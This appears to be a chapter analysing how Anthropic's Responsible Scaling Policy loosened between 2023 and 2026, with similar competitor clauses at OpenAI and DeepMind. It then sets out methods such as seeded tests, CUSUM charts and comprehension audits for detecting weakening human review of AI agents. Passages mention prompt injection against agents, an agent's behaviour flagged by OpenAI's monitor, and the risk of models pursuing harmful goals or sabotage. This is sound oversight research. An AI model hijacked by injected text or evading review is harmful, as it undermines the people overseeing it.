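When a company publishes a safety promise, anyone can compare it with later versions, whereas a doctor who searches the screen less carefully than last year leaves no record of the old habit. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, with notes on the changes. The company faces the same pressure as the firms in the two-firm game, where each gains by skipping a safeguard, and it wrote the policy partly to resist it.

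### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) organised the first version around AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level matched certain dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required. A level 3 model, for example, might substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, so Anthropic would have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them. If the company became able to build stronger models before it could provide the required safeguards, it would pause training or delay release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

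Anthropic's rules required it to test a model every three months, and also each time the model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to design tests that a model would fail at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. If a model only just passed one test, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level.

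In a footnote, Anthropic said it would judge its models' risk as if no other advanced AI existed, because otherwise each company could use the others to excuse itself. If rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic could substantially loosen the policy only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

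In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic called the pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally".

### Small revisions in 2024 and 2025

The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), opened with what looks like the same promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". But the clause on competitors had changed, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only in an emergency on the scale of a rogue state. From October 2024, it could lower them if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, while pressing the US government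 to act.

The testing rules also loosened. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short during the first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and the new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and the new policy no longer specified that margin. Anthropic explained that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests and that nobody could yet estimate such margins with confidence. Both explanations are plausible, but in each case the company relaxed a standard after missing it. The revision was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold instead of just running tests chosen in advance.

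Anthropic made two further changes in 2025. In March, it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models at the level below, because it said dangerous abilities do not emerge in distinct steps. In May, it narrowed the security standard for level 3, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. The previous version had exempted it from stopping only insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from a few thieves. It narrowed the standard in the same month that it activated the level 3 safeguards and first had to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the opening promise unchanged.

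### Version 3.0 and the appendix on competitors

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped the pause commitment. The new introduction replaced the aim of keeping risks acceptable with that of ensuring that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". A model whose risks the company considered unacceptable under the old aim could meet the new one if its benefits were large enough.

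The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic remained committed to its level 3 protections. Stronger measures, such as security against theft by most state-backed attackers, became recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' conduct matters |
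|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | It doesn't, except in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 to May 2025 | Anthropic does not train or deploy the model | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | Anthropic has no general duty to pause | Anthropic must delay only if it has a clear lead or all relevant rivals have strong safeguards |
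| July 2026 | As in February, with a reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause | As in February |

An appendix sets out the commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it must match their safeguards and delay until it has done so. Another commitment also covers other models. If even one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay.

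Williams and Freund observe that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did less, but now it begins with weaker ones and raises them if others do more. The two arrangements differ in how many companies have to behave well. One careless rival was enough to permit a loosening under the 2024 clause, and one is now enough to prevent the appendix's duty to match from applying. If each of five rivals had an independent 80% chance of being careful, all five would be careful only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

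Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. Revisions since February have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews. In July, it stopped promising completely unredacted risk assessments to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees.

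### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says that thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. This ambiguity makes it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because a company can treat a doubtful case as a crossed threshold, as Anthropic says it did when it activated its level 3 safeguards.

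Anthropic also cites slow government action. In 2023 it hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time models reached the higher levels, but American policy turned towards competitiveness and growth. This was a real change, and an honest company could reasonably revise a plan that had depended on government help.

The remaining reason is that one company can't achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic quotes the research institute RAND, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". But Anthropic had promised to pause in exactly the case where it couldn't provide the required safeguards.

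The decision to pause depends on whether a pause by one company would do any good. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company argues in its policy that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

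The argument against pausing is more convincing for some dangers than for others. If five companies have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, an attacker needs only one of them, so the risk hardly changes when a single company withdraws its model. Suppose instead that each company has an independent 1% chance per year of losing control of its own system. The chance that at least one does so is 4.9%, and it falls to 3.9% if one careful company stops. For the total to stay at 4.9%, the risk at each of the other four would have to rise to about 1.25%. In this example, the argument holds only if the careful company's presence lowers each rival's risk by at least a fifth. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic has such an effect.

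Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that competition can also create a strong "race to the top", in which good practices help a company to recruit and rivals then copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in it. This corresponds to the version of the two-firm game in which people can see who checks and reward them for it. The early history of Anthropic's policy provides some evidence for the effect. Within months of the first version, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had one. But copying a framework is easier than stopping work under it, and the policy's promise to stop did not last.

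### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2024 because they expected it to stop if necessary can't easily take back two years of work.

Defenders can point out that the policy always allowed the board to amend it, and that since 2024 the competitor clause, in a footnote, had made the promise in the first sentence conditional. Williams and Freund accept the point about the clause, but say Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct people who believed it was.

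They still prefer the new policy, on balance. They think that once Anthropic could no longer meet the old standard, it could only pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper while using the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. The escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. The company also had a reason not to admit that it had reached the old thresholds, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A strict rule can therefore cause drift in the judgement of the people who decide whether it applies.

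Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that one of their main purposes was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. For that, falling short had to be embarrassing, but commitments didn't have to be "ironclad". Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against biological misuse. But embarrassment works only while the standard stays fixed, and a company that expects to miss a deadline can avoid some of the embarrassment by moving the deadline first.

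### A moving threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to keep a standard fixed. Until February 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. On February 10, the company judged that its latest model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to establish and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

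Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all its more capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold, and it published one on the same day, February 10. So although it looks as if the threshold was moved just before a model reached it, Anthropic had in effect accepted much of what the lower threshold required.

Anthropic then revised the higher threshold in April and again in July. Under the July wording, AI has to speed up overall progress, not just make up for a slowdown. If progress would have halved without AI, and AI doubled it back to its earlier pace, the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not indicate.

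On November 5, the evaluator METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to private data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic had already warned in an earlier filing that it might be about to meet the threshold, so the timing doesn't prove that METR's review had any influence.

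The 2025 wording would have required a company without adequate safeguards at such a threshold to stop. The current policy instead requires Anthropic to work on a list of measures, such as keeping full logs of its AI development and searching them for signs of trouble.

### What the new policy added

Williams and Freund stress that version 3.0 left existing safeguards in place and added ways for outsiders to see what Anthropic is doing. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains why it is going ahead. If it goes ahead partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and the company must disclose what it knows about those rivals. The 2023 footnote didn't allow the company to use rivals' models as a justification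 at all.

Anthropic publishes a Roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company completed one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways past its biological-weapons filters and compared the results with those of outside hackers it pays to find them. In February it had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so it probably didn't choose the goal for being easy.

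METR's review is better evidence that the new arrangements can work, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether it had done so. The policy requires a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one. In other cases, readers still rely on Anthropic's own reporting.

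### A delay that no rule required

Anthropic's actions after February suggest that competition does not always weaken safeguards. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and the model's alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had forced the decision.

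Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes the CEO's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind Anthropic, the delay would erase nearly half of Anthropic's lead.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. He had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times takes the gap as a sign of commercial pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost absurdly small. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waiting periods would add at most 84 days in total.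 Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a small first step, and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

So Anthropic's written commitment to pause became weaker over three years, while its conduct in late 2026 was more cautious than the policy required. An auditor would have to look at both to learn that Anthropic had delayed and that it could end the delay whenever it liked. Rivals also have less reason to expect another delay when a company announces one afterwards than when a rule requires it. That matters because, in the repeated version of the two-firm game, each firm keeps checking because it expects the other to check next month.

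Some steps in this history fit the definition of drift better than others. Version 3.0 doesn't fit well, because Anthropic announced it, explained it and drew a lot of criticism for it. The 2024 competitor clause fits much better, because it made the central promise conditional and many readers apparently did not notice. The 2025 change that narrowed the security standard is similar, although the company recorded it in its changelog. These earlier changes also made version 3.0 easier to defend, because the promise Anthropic gave up in 2026 already had an exception.

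The hardest part of the test is endorsement. Suppose Anthropic had published the current policy in October 2023, a month after the first. It would have had to explain why rivals' behaviour, which it had just rejected as an excuse, justified dropping the pause, and it is hard to imagine its supporters accepting that. But those supporters did not know how little governments would do in the next two years. People who approve of the whole change should be able to say which part they accept because of this new evidence and which part they accept because they got used to the earlier revisions.

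### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. This clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause, which applied as soon as a rival was about to pass a threshold, even if the rival had not released anything.

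Google DeepMind recommended certain safeguards for the whole industry in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Each clause is reasonable from one company's point of view, but together they could produce a feedback loop. Suppose three companies have safeguards worth 10, 9 and 8 on some scale, and a newcomer releases a dangerous system with safeguards worth 3. If each company may drop to just above the weakest, all three could end up at 4, though only the newcomer was careless to begin with. Anthropic warned that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, but clauses like these could also let those developers determine how strong everyone else's safeguards are. OpenAI's requirement to announce any adjustment makes such a decline easier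 to notice, though not necessarily easier to stop.

The companies published these clauses before using them, so the clauses themselves are not drift. Drift would begin if the companies applied them more and more freely, for example by treating a rumoured release as a confirmed one.

### A weakness the industry has learned to live with

Outsiders can compare written policies, but companies also accept risks less formally, as the security researcher Johann Rehberger described in December 2025. AI agents remain vulnerable to prompt injection because they can't reliably tell their user's instructions from a stranger's. Companies know this and warn about it in their documentation, but they keep giving agents more access to private data and accounts. Rehberger argues that they have come to treat the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety, which is normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense.

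The industry's position looks worse than the space shuttle program's in one respect, because criminals deliberately look for weak agents, whereas cold weather affected the shuttle's O-rings by chance. Criminals will look harder as agents gain access to more money and data. A quiet year may mean only that attackers had easier targets. The earlier formula, by which n clean inspections put the likely rate of harm below 3/n, holds only if next year's conditions resemble last year's, and attackers can change those conditions on purpose.

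In another respect the industry is in a better position than NASA was, because companies have tried to reduce the weakness instead of just getting used to it. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that new defences had cut the success rate of such attacks on its browser agent from 23.6% to 11.2% in its own tests. In November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with newer defences, in a different test, and acknowledged that the remaining risk was still meaningful. NASA's engineers also made repairs after each worrying flight, but they had no comparable measurements showing that the fault was becoming rarer.

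A lower success rate doesn't guarantee less harm, however. If attacks succeed a tenth as often but agents face twenty times as many of them, the number of successful attacks doubles. Each success may also do more damage if the agent can now make payments as well as read pages. And a company's tests include only the attacks its staff thought of, which is one reason Willison wanted outside confirmation of Anthropic's more recent claims.

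Rehberger's charge therefore fits some companies better than others. A company that measures attacks, limits what an agent can do after it reads text from strangers, and widens the agent's access only when the measurements improve is adapting to evidence. If it widens access because rivals have done so and nothing terrible has happened, it is drifting, even if it publishes a warning every time. A company can keep publishing warnings after it has stopped giving the danger any weight. Most users know little about the risk they are accepting, so their continued use is poor evidence that they would endorse it if they understood it.

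### The missing comparison firm

Anthropic's history fits the view that competition weakens safety commitments, but it can't establish that competition was the cause. The company also grew rapidly, learned that some of its early rules were impractical, and prepared to sell shares to the public. A firm with no rivals might have dropped the same rules because they were expensive or badly written. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a similar firm that faced less competition over the same years, and there is none among the leading developers.

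Researchers could still make a rougher comparison using the safety frameworks that a dozen companies now publish. People who did not know the dates could classify each revision as tighter, looser or neutral. Researchers could then check whether companies loosen their policies more often in the months after a rival releases a stronger model than at other times. If they do not, competition would be a less likely explanation. A new law or a change in public opinion could affect all the companies at once, so the comparison would tell researchers little unless the timing of revisions differed between companies.

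Changes in safety commitments can be tracked this way only at companies that make specific promises and keep the old versions online. Anthropic's revisions are easy to criticise because it wrote down exact numbers in 2023 and has logged its changes since. A company that promised nothing has no baseline, so its record would show no drift however careless it became.

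## How to detect drift

The figure a team is most likely to have is its approval rate, because the software logs it automatically, but it is a poor measure of how carefully people check. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are bad. A reviewer who rejects only the 10 bad actions has an approval rate of 99%, while one who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%.

| Reviewer | Actions approved | Bad actions caught |
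|---|---|---|
| Rejects every bad action and nothing else | 99% | 10 |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects 10 actions at random | 99% | 0.1 on average |
| Rejects 60 actions, including 9 bad ones | 94% | 9 |

If 1% of an agent's actions are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. Someone who rejects 1% of actions at random also approves 99%. The approval rate also changes when the agent does. If an update halves the number of bad actions, a perfect reviewer's approval rate rises to 99.5%. The rate would rise by the same amount if the agent stayed the same and the reviewer began to miss half of its bad actions.

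*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing how often people override a machine with the machine's measured error rate. Someone who never overrides a machine that makes errors is not reviewing it. The comparison would identify a reviewer who approves everything, but not one who rejects at random. For much the same reason, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well.

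Reviewers' impressions are also an unreliable way to detect drift. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed faults that caused no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific change they were reviewing.

### Recording a baseline

Before starting to use an agent, a team can record how many planted errors its reviewers catch, how much sound work they wrongly reject, how long they spend reading, and what the team's rules are and why. This baseline might take a few days to record, and the team can't record it later.

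The lack of such a record caused a problem in US aviation. In 2013 the regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because automation was eroding their skill. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator could not easily determine how often pilots did so (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*).

A baseline can mislead if people were unusually careful while someone was measuring them, or if the work later gets harder, so it helps to keep the test cases as well as the scores.

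### Seeded tests and the evidence from airports

A seeded test places a known error or hazard among real work to measure whether reviewers catch it. Airports have the longest records of such tests. At many airports, software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test.

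Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). The tests were taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The researchers first asked how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from lucky ones. With about 100 tests per screener, real differences between people accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, which is enough for comparing groups. Psychologists recommend at least 80%, and ideally 90%, before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 80% took 214 tests per screener on average, and reaching 90% took 481.

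Buser and colleagues then compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the inserted images had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the real items. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the inserted images. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners, or tracking the same screeners over time, than for estimating how many real threats get through.

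Scores also rose over the four years. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Seeded tests could therefore miss drift, because growing familiarity with the tests could hide a decline in people's ability to spot anything new.

Screeners may also learn to recognize the inserted test images rather than real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 inserted images. About a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images projected onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those projected onto bags, so more careful placement could probably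 fix much of it.

A team using an AI agent could plant dangerous commands in its permission prompts to measure how often people catch them, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. The team would have to make sure that approving a planted command never runs it. Planting faults in real code is riskier, because if every reviewer misses one, somebody has to remove it before release. Planted cases also make danger more common than usual, and people are better at finding things that turn up often. If one prompt in 50 is a test but only one in 5,000 is really dangerous, the measured catch rate will probably be too high.

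In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose testing the people who review agents' work at leading AI companies by planting flaws across everything the agents do, not just the work that reaches a reviewer. If automated monitors send half of the flaws to reviewers, and reviewers catch 90% of those, the company catches only 45% of all the flaws. Companies have tested their automated monitors in a similar way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no company that had run and published such a test of its human reviewers.

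When reviewers catch a smaller share of errors than before, they may have become worse at recognising errors or more reluctant to object. To tell which, a team must also count how often reviewers flag sound work. Gan and Gan use a standard measure of the ability to tell good work from bad, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of errors a reviewer flags, F is the share of sound work she flags, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve.

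A reviewer who flags 50% of errors and 5% of sound work has a d′ of about 1.64. Suppose she becomes reluctant to delay her colleagues and flags only 1% of sound work. With the same d′, she now catches about 25% of errors, half as many as before, even though her ability to tell errors from sound work hasn't changed.

### How many planted cases a team needs

Suppose a team wants to detect a fall in its catch rate from 17% to 5%, the decline that Anthropic reported among its testers. The number of planted cases it needs in each period is roughly

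n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With 0.17 and 0.05, n is about 103.

A developer who sees 50 prompts each working day, one of them planted, would need about five months to get through 103 planted cases. A team of ten would need about two weeks. Most teams can therefore measure the group's catch rate much sooner than any one member's. The same people should take part in both periods, since the group's rate would fall even without drift if its two most careful reviewers left.

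Smaller declines are much harder to detect. A fall from 17% to 11% is half as large, but detecting it takes about 520 cases per period. Airports run enough tests to detect slight changes. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners under a high workload caught 2% fewer inserted items after ten minutes, and their detection rate then fell faster as the shift went on.

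### A chart for small, steady declines

Drift often happens in steps too small to detect by comparing one period with the next. Suppose a team plants 100 test cases a month and normally catches 17, but then catches 16 the next month, 15 the month after, and so on. A drop of one doesn't stand out because chance alone can move the monthly count by about 7 in either direction.

A cumulative-sum chart, a tool from factory quality control, adds up the shortfalls instead. Each month the team subtracts the month's figure from 17, subtracts another 2 to allow for ordinary bad luck, and adds the result to a running total. The team resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and investigates if it reaches 15.

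| Month | Cases caught | Shortfall from 17 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| 7 | 10 | 7 | 15 |

The team would investigate in month 7. If it had compared each month separately with the original 17, it would have waited until month 8, when the count drops to 9, outside the usual range. That simpler test would also raise a false alarm every few years, while the chart would raise one less than once in twenty years on average. Real counts would be more irregular, so the chart might signal the drift a few months earlier or later.

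The method depends on keeping the original target. If a manager replaces 17 with the previous year's average every January, the chart will miss much of a slow decline, like the one in the MD-80's greasing schedule. The chart also can't show why the count fell.

### Review time and depth

Teams that don't want to plant errors can look for signs of effort in their records, which takes little work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth.

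However, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The code probably spent longer waiting for reviewers, so the increase is not good evidence that they reviewed it more carefully.

Yu and colleagues' results could reflect justified trust rather than habituation. A reviewer who learns that errors are rare has good reason to inspect less, like the developer who stopped after 40 clean checks, and better code also leaves less to comment on. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits the results better, because they expect reviewers with good reason to trust the agents to approve more but inspect just as closely. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved.

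The choice of measure can even reverse the result. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies of the same dataset have found both more and less review effort, depending on which agents and projects they included. A team should therefore choose its definitions before looking at the numbers.

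Elapsed time is more useful when split into stages, because the total doesn't show where the delay occurred. In an incident that Pistillo and colleagues cite, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. Nearly all of the delay came after the review began.

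None of these times shows whether the reviewer thought for herself. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. If a reviewer initially disagrees with the machine in 10% of cases but overrules it in only 1%, she gives way in nine out of ten disagreements. She may be right to, but the record lets somebody check those cases. The drawback is that she has to do the work before the machine can save her any effort.

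### Judging the same cases again

Yu and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers or the code had changed. Judging a fixed set of cases again later can help separate the two. The imaginary software team could keep 40 of the code changes it reviewed in January and judge them again each December, without looking at its earlier verdicts.

Suppose the team approved 24 of the 40 cases (60%) in January, and by December it approves 75% of its current work. If it reviews the 40 cases again and still approves 24, the agent's work has probably improved. If it now approves 30 of them, the team's standard has become more lenient.

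Reviewing old cases again takes perhaps a day a year, but people may remember them, and old code eventually stops resembling current work. The right answer can also change, for instance when someone finds a security hole in a tool everyone thought was safe. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this problem for judgements about fairness, where people's idea of the correct outcome may drift. So when a verdict changes, the team has to ask what new evidence justifies the change. Nobody seems to have tested the method on people who supervise AI agents.

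### Working and explaining without AI

Good results with AI can hide a loss of skill. In a model by Gan and Gan, an organisation with an excellent automated checker lets its staff fall out of practice. It catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but 21.5% when the checker first fails. An organisation with a weaker checker keeps practising, and catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. An organisation that measured only its everyday results would think the first arrangement was much safer. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not from real workplaces.

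To find out whether they have lost skill, people have to do some of the work without AI, as the Polish doctors did in the colonoscopies that suggested a decline. Gan and Gan, who describe their proposals as unvalidated, recommend scoring people alone, people with the checker, and the checker alone on comparable new cases. If people with the checker do no better than the checker alone, they may be deferring to it. Using prepared cases avoids exposing customers or patients to extra mistakes, but the tests still take up staff time, and staff may try harder than usual. In the model, even 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would be too few to detect the loss of skill over a single period.

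*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a different unaided test. Auditors would pick a piece of AI-assisted research or code and ask the people responsible to explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. The meeting might last up to ninety minutes, and auditors would give little notice so that people could not learn the answers beforehand.

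If people can't explain a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they can't explain 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. But finding one failure doesn't show that understanding is declining. By the sample-size formula above, detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% would take about 430 audits per period, so the proposal is better suited to finding serious gaps in understanding than to tracking gradual drift.

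### Rules, practice and incidents

When software keeps logs, an auditor can easily compare the written rules with what people do. For example, the auditor can list every standing permission and check whether the policy allows it. The rules can also drift, as they did at NASA, so the auditor needs to compare the current rules with the originals.

Logs may record that a review took place even when it changed nothing. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control but weaken their actual control. It suggests checking past cases to see whether reviewers could have changed the outcome.

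Unlike planted errors, incident reports cover real harm, but they arrive late. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an AI system that had 22 incidents in production. People noticed about 70% of them by looking at what users saw, and some went undetected for up to 60 days. A retrospective audit found that the system's checks would have prevented none of the incidents but could block 87% of repeats.

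The number of reports can also stay steady while safety gets worse. If an agent makes 20 serious errors a month and people notice half, they file 10 reports. If it later makes 40 and they notice a quarter, they still file 10. Reports of near misses (errors that somebody caught in time) have the same weakness, because a careless team notices fewer of them.

To reduce this problem, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that a company take a random sample of AI-generated work and record who reviewed it, what defects people later found, when they found them and how serious the defects were. If people used to find most defects during review and now find them after release, review has probably weakened. The company would first need to agree on what counts as a defect, which is fairly easy for code but much harder for a scientific analysis.

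### Looking for value erosion in trade-offs

A team can come to care less about its customers' privacy without any of these error counts showing it. To detect value erosion, an auditor has to look at past decisions in which keeping to the value meant giving something else up.

For the software team, she could collect every decision from the past two years in which privacy conflicted with a release date. For each, she would record how serious the privacy risk was, how long the delay would have been, and what the team did. Suppose the team chose privacy in 8 of 10 conflicts in the first year and 4 of 10 in the second. The team may have come to care less about privacy, or the second year's delays may have been longer. It would be fairer to compare the longest delays the team accepted for similar risks in each year. If it once postponed a release by ten days and now refuses to wait two for a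 similar risk, it is giving privacy less weight than before.

With so few decisions, a gap as large as 8 against 4 would arise by chance about one time in six even if nothing had changed. The audit can give people specific decisions to defend, but it usually can't prove a trend. It also misses conflicts that nobody recorded. A team that has stopped caring about privacy may have no conflicts on file because no one objects any more. The auditor should also check a random sample of releases for privacy problems that nobody raised.

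The written reasons for each decision can be misleading too. Bate and Lloyd (2026) point out in *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* that generative AI can produce a polished, balanced justification for a contested decision while making the real trade-off harder to see. They call the resulting shift in what feels reasonable "value drift". For example, a small business might still promise good service, but come to mean instant AI-written replies instead of careful judgement.

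Bate and Lloyd recommend that organisations periodically review AI-influenced decisions in areas such as hiring, watch for changes in what words like "fairness" mean in practice, and make clear who is responsible for the reasoning behind each decision. These suggestions are sensible, but Bate and Lloyd don't report testing whether following them helps organisations detect drift sooner.

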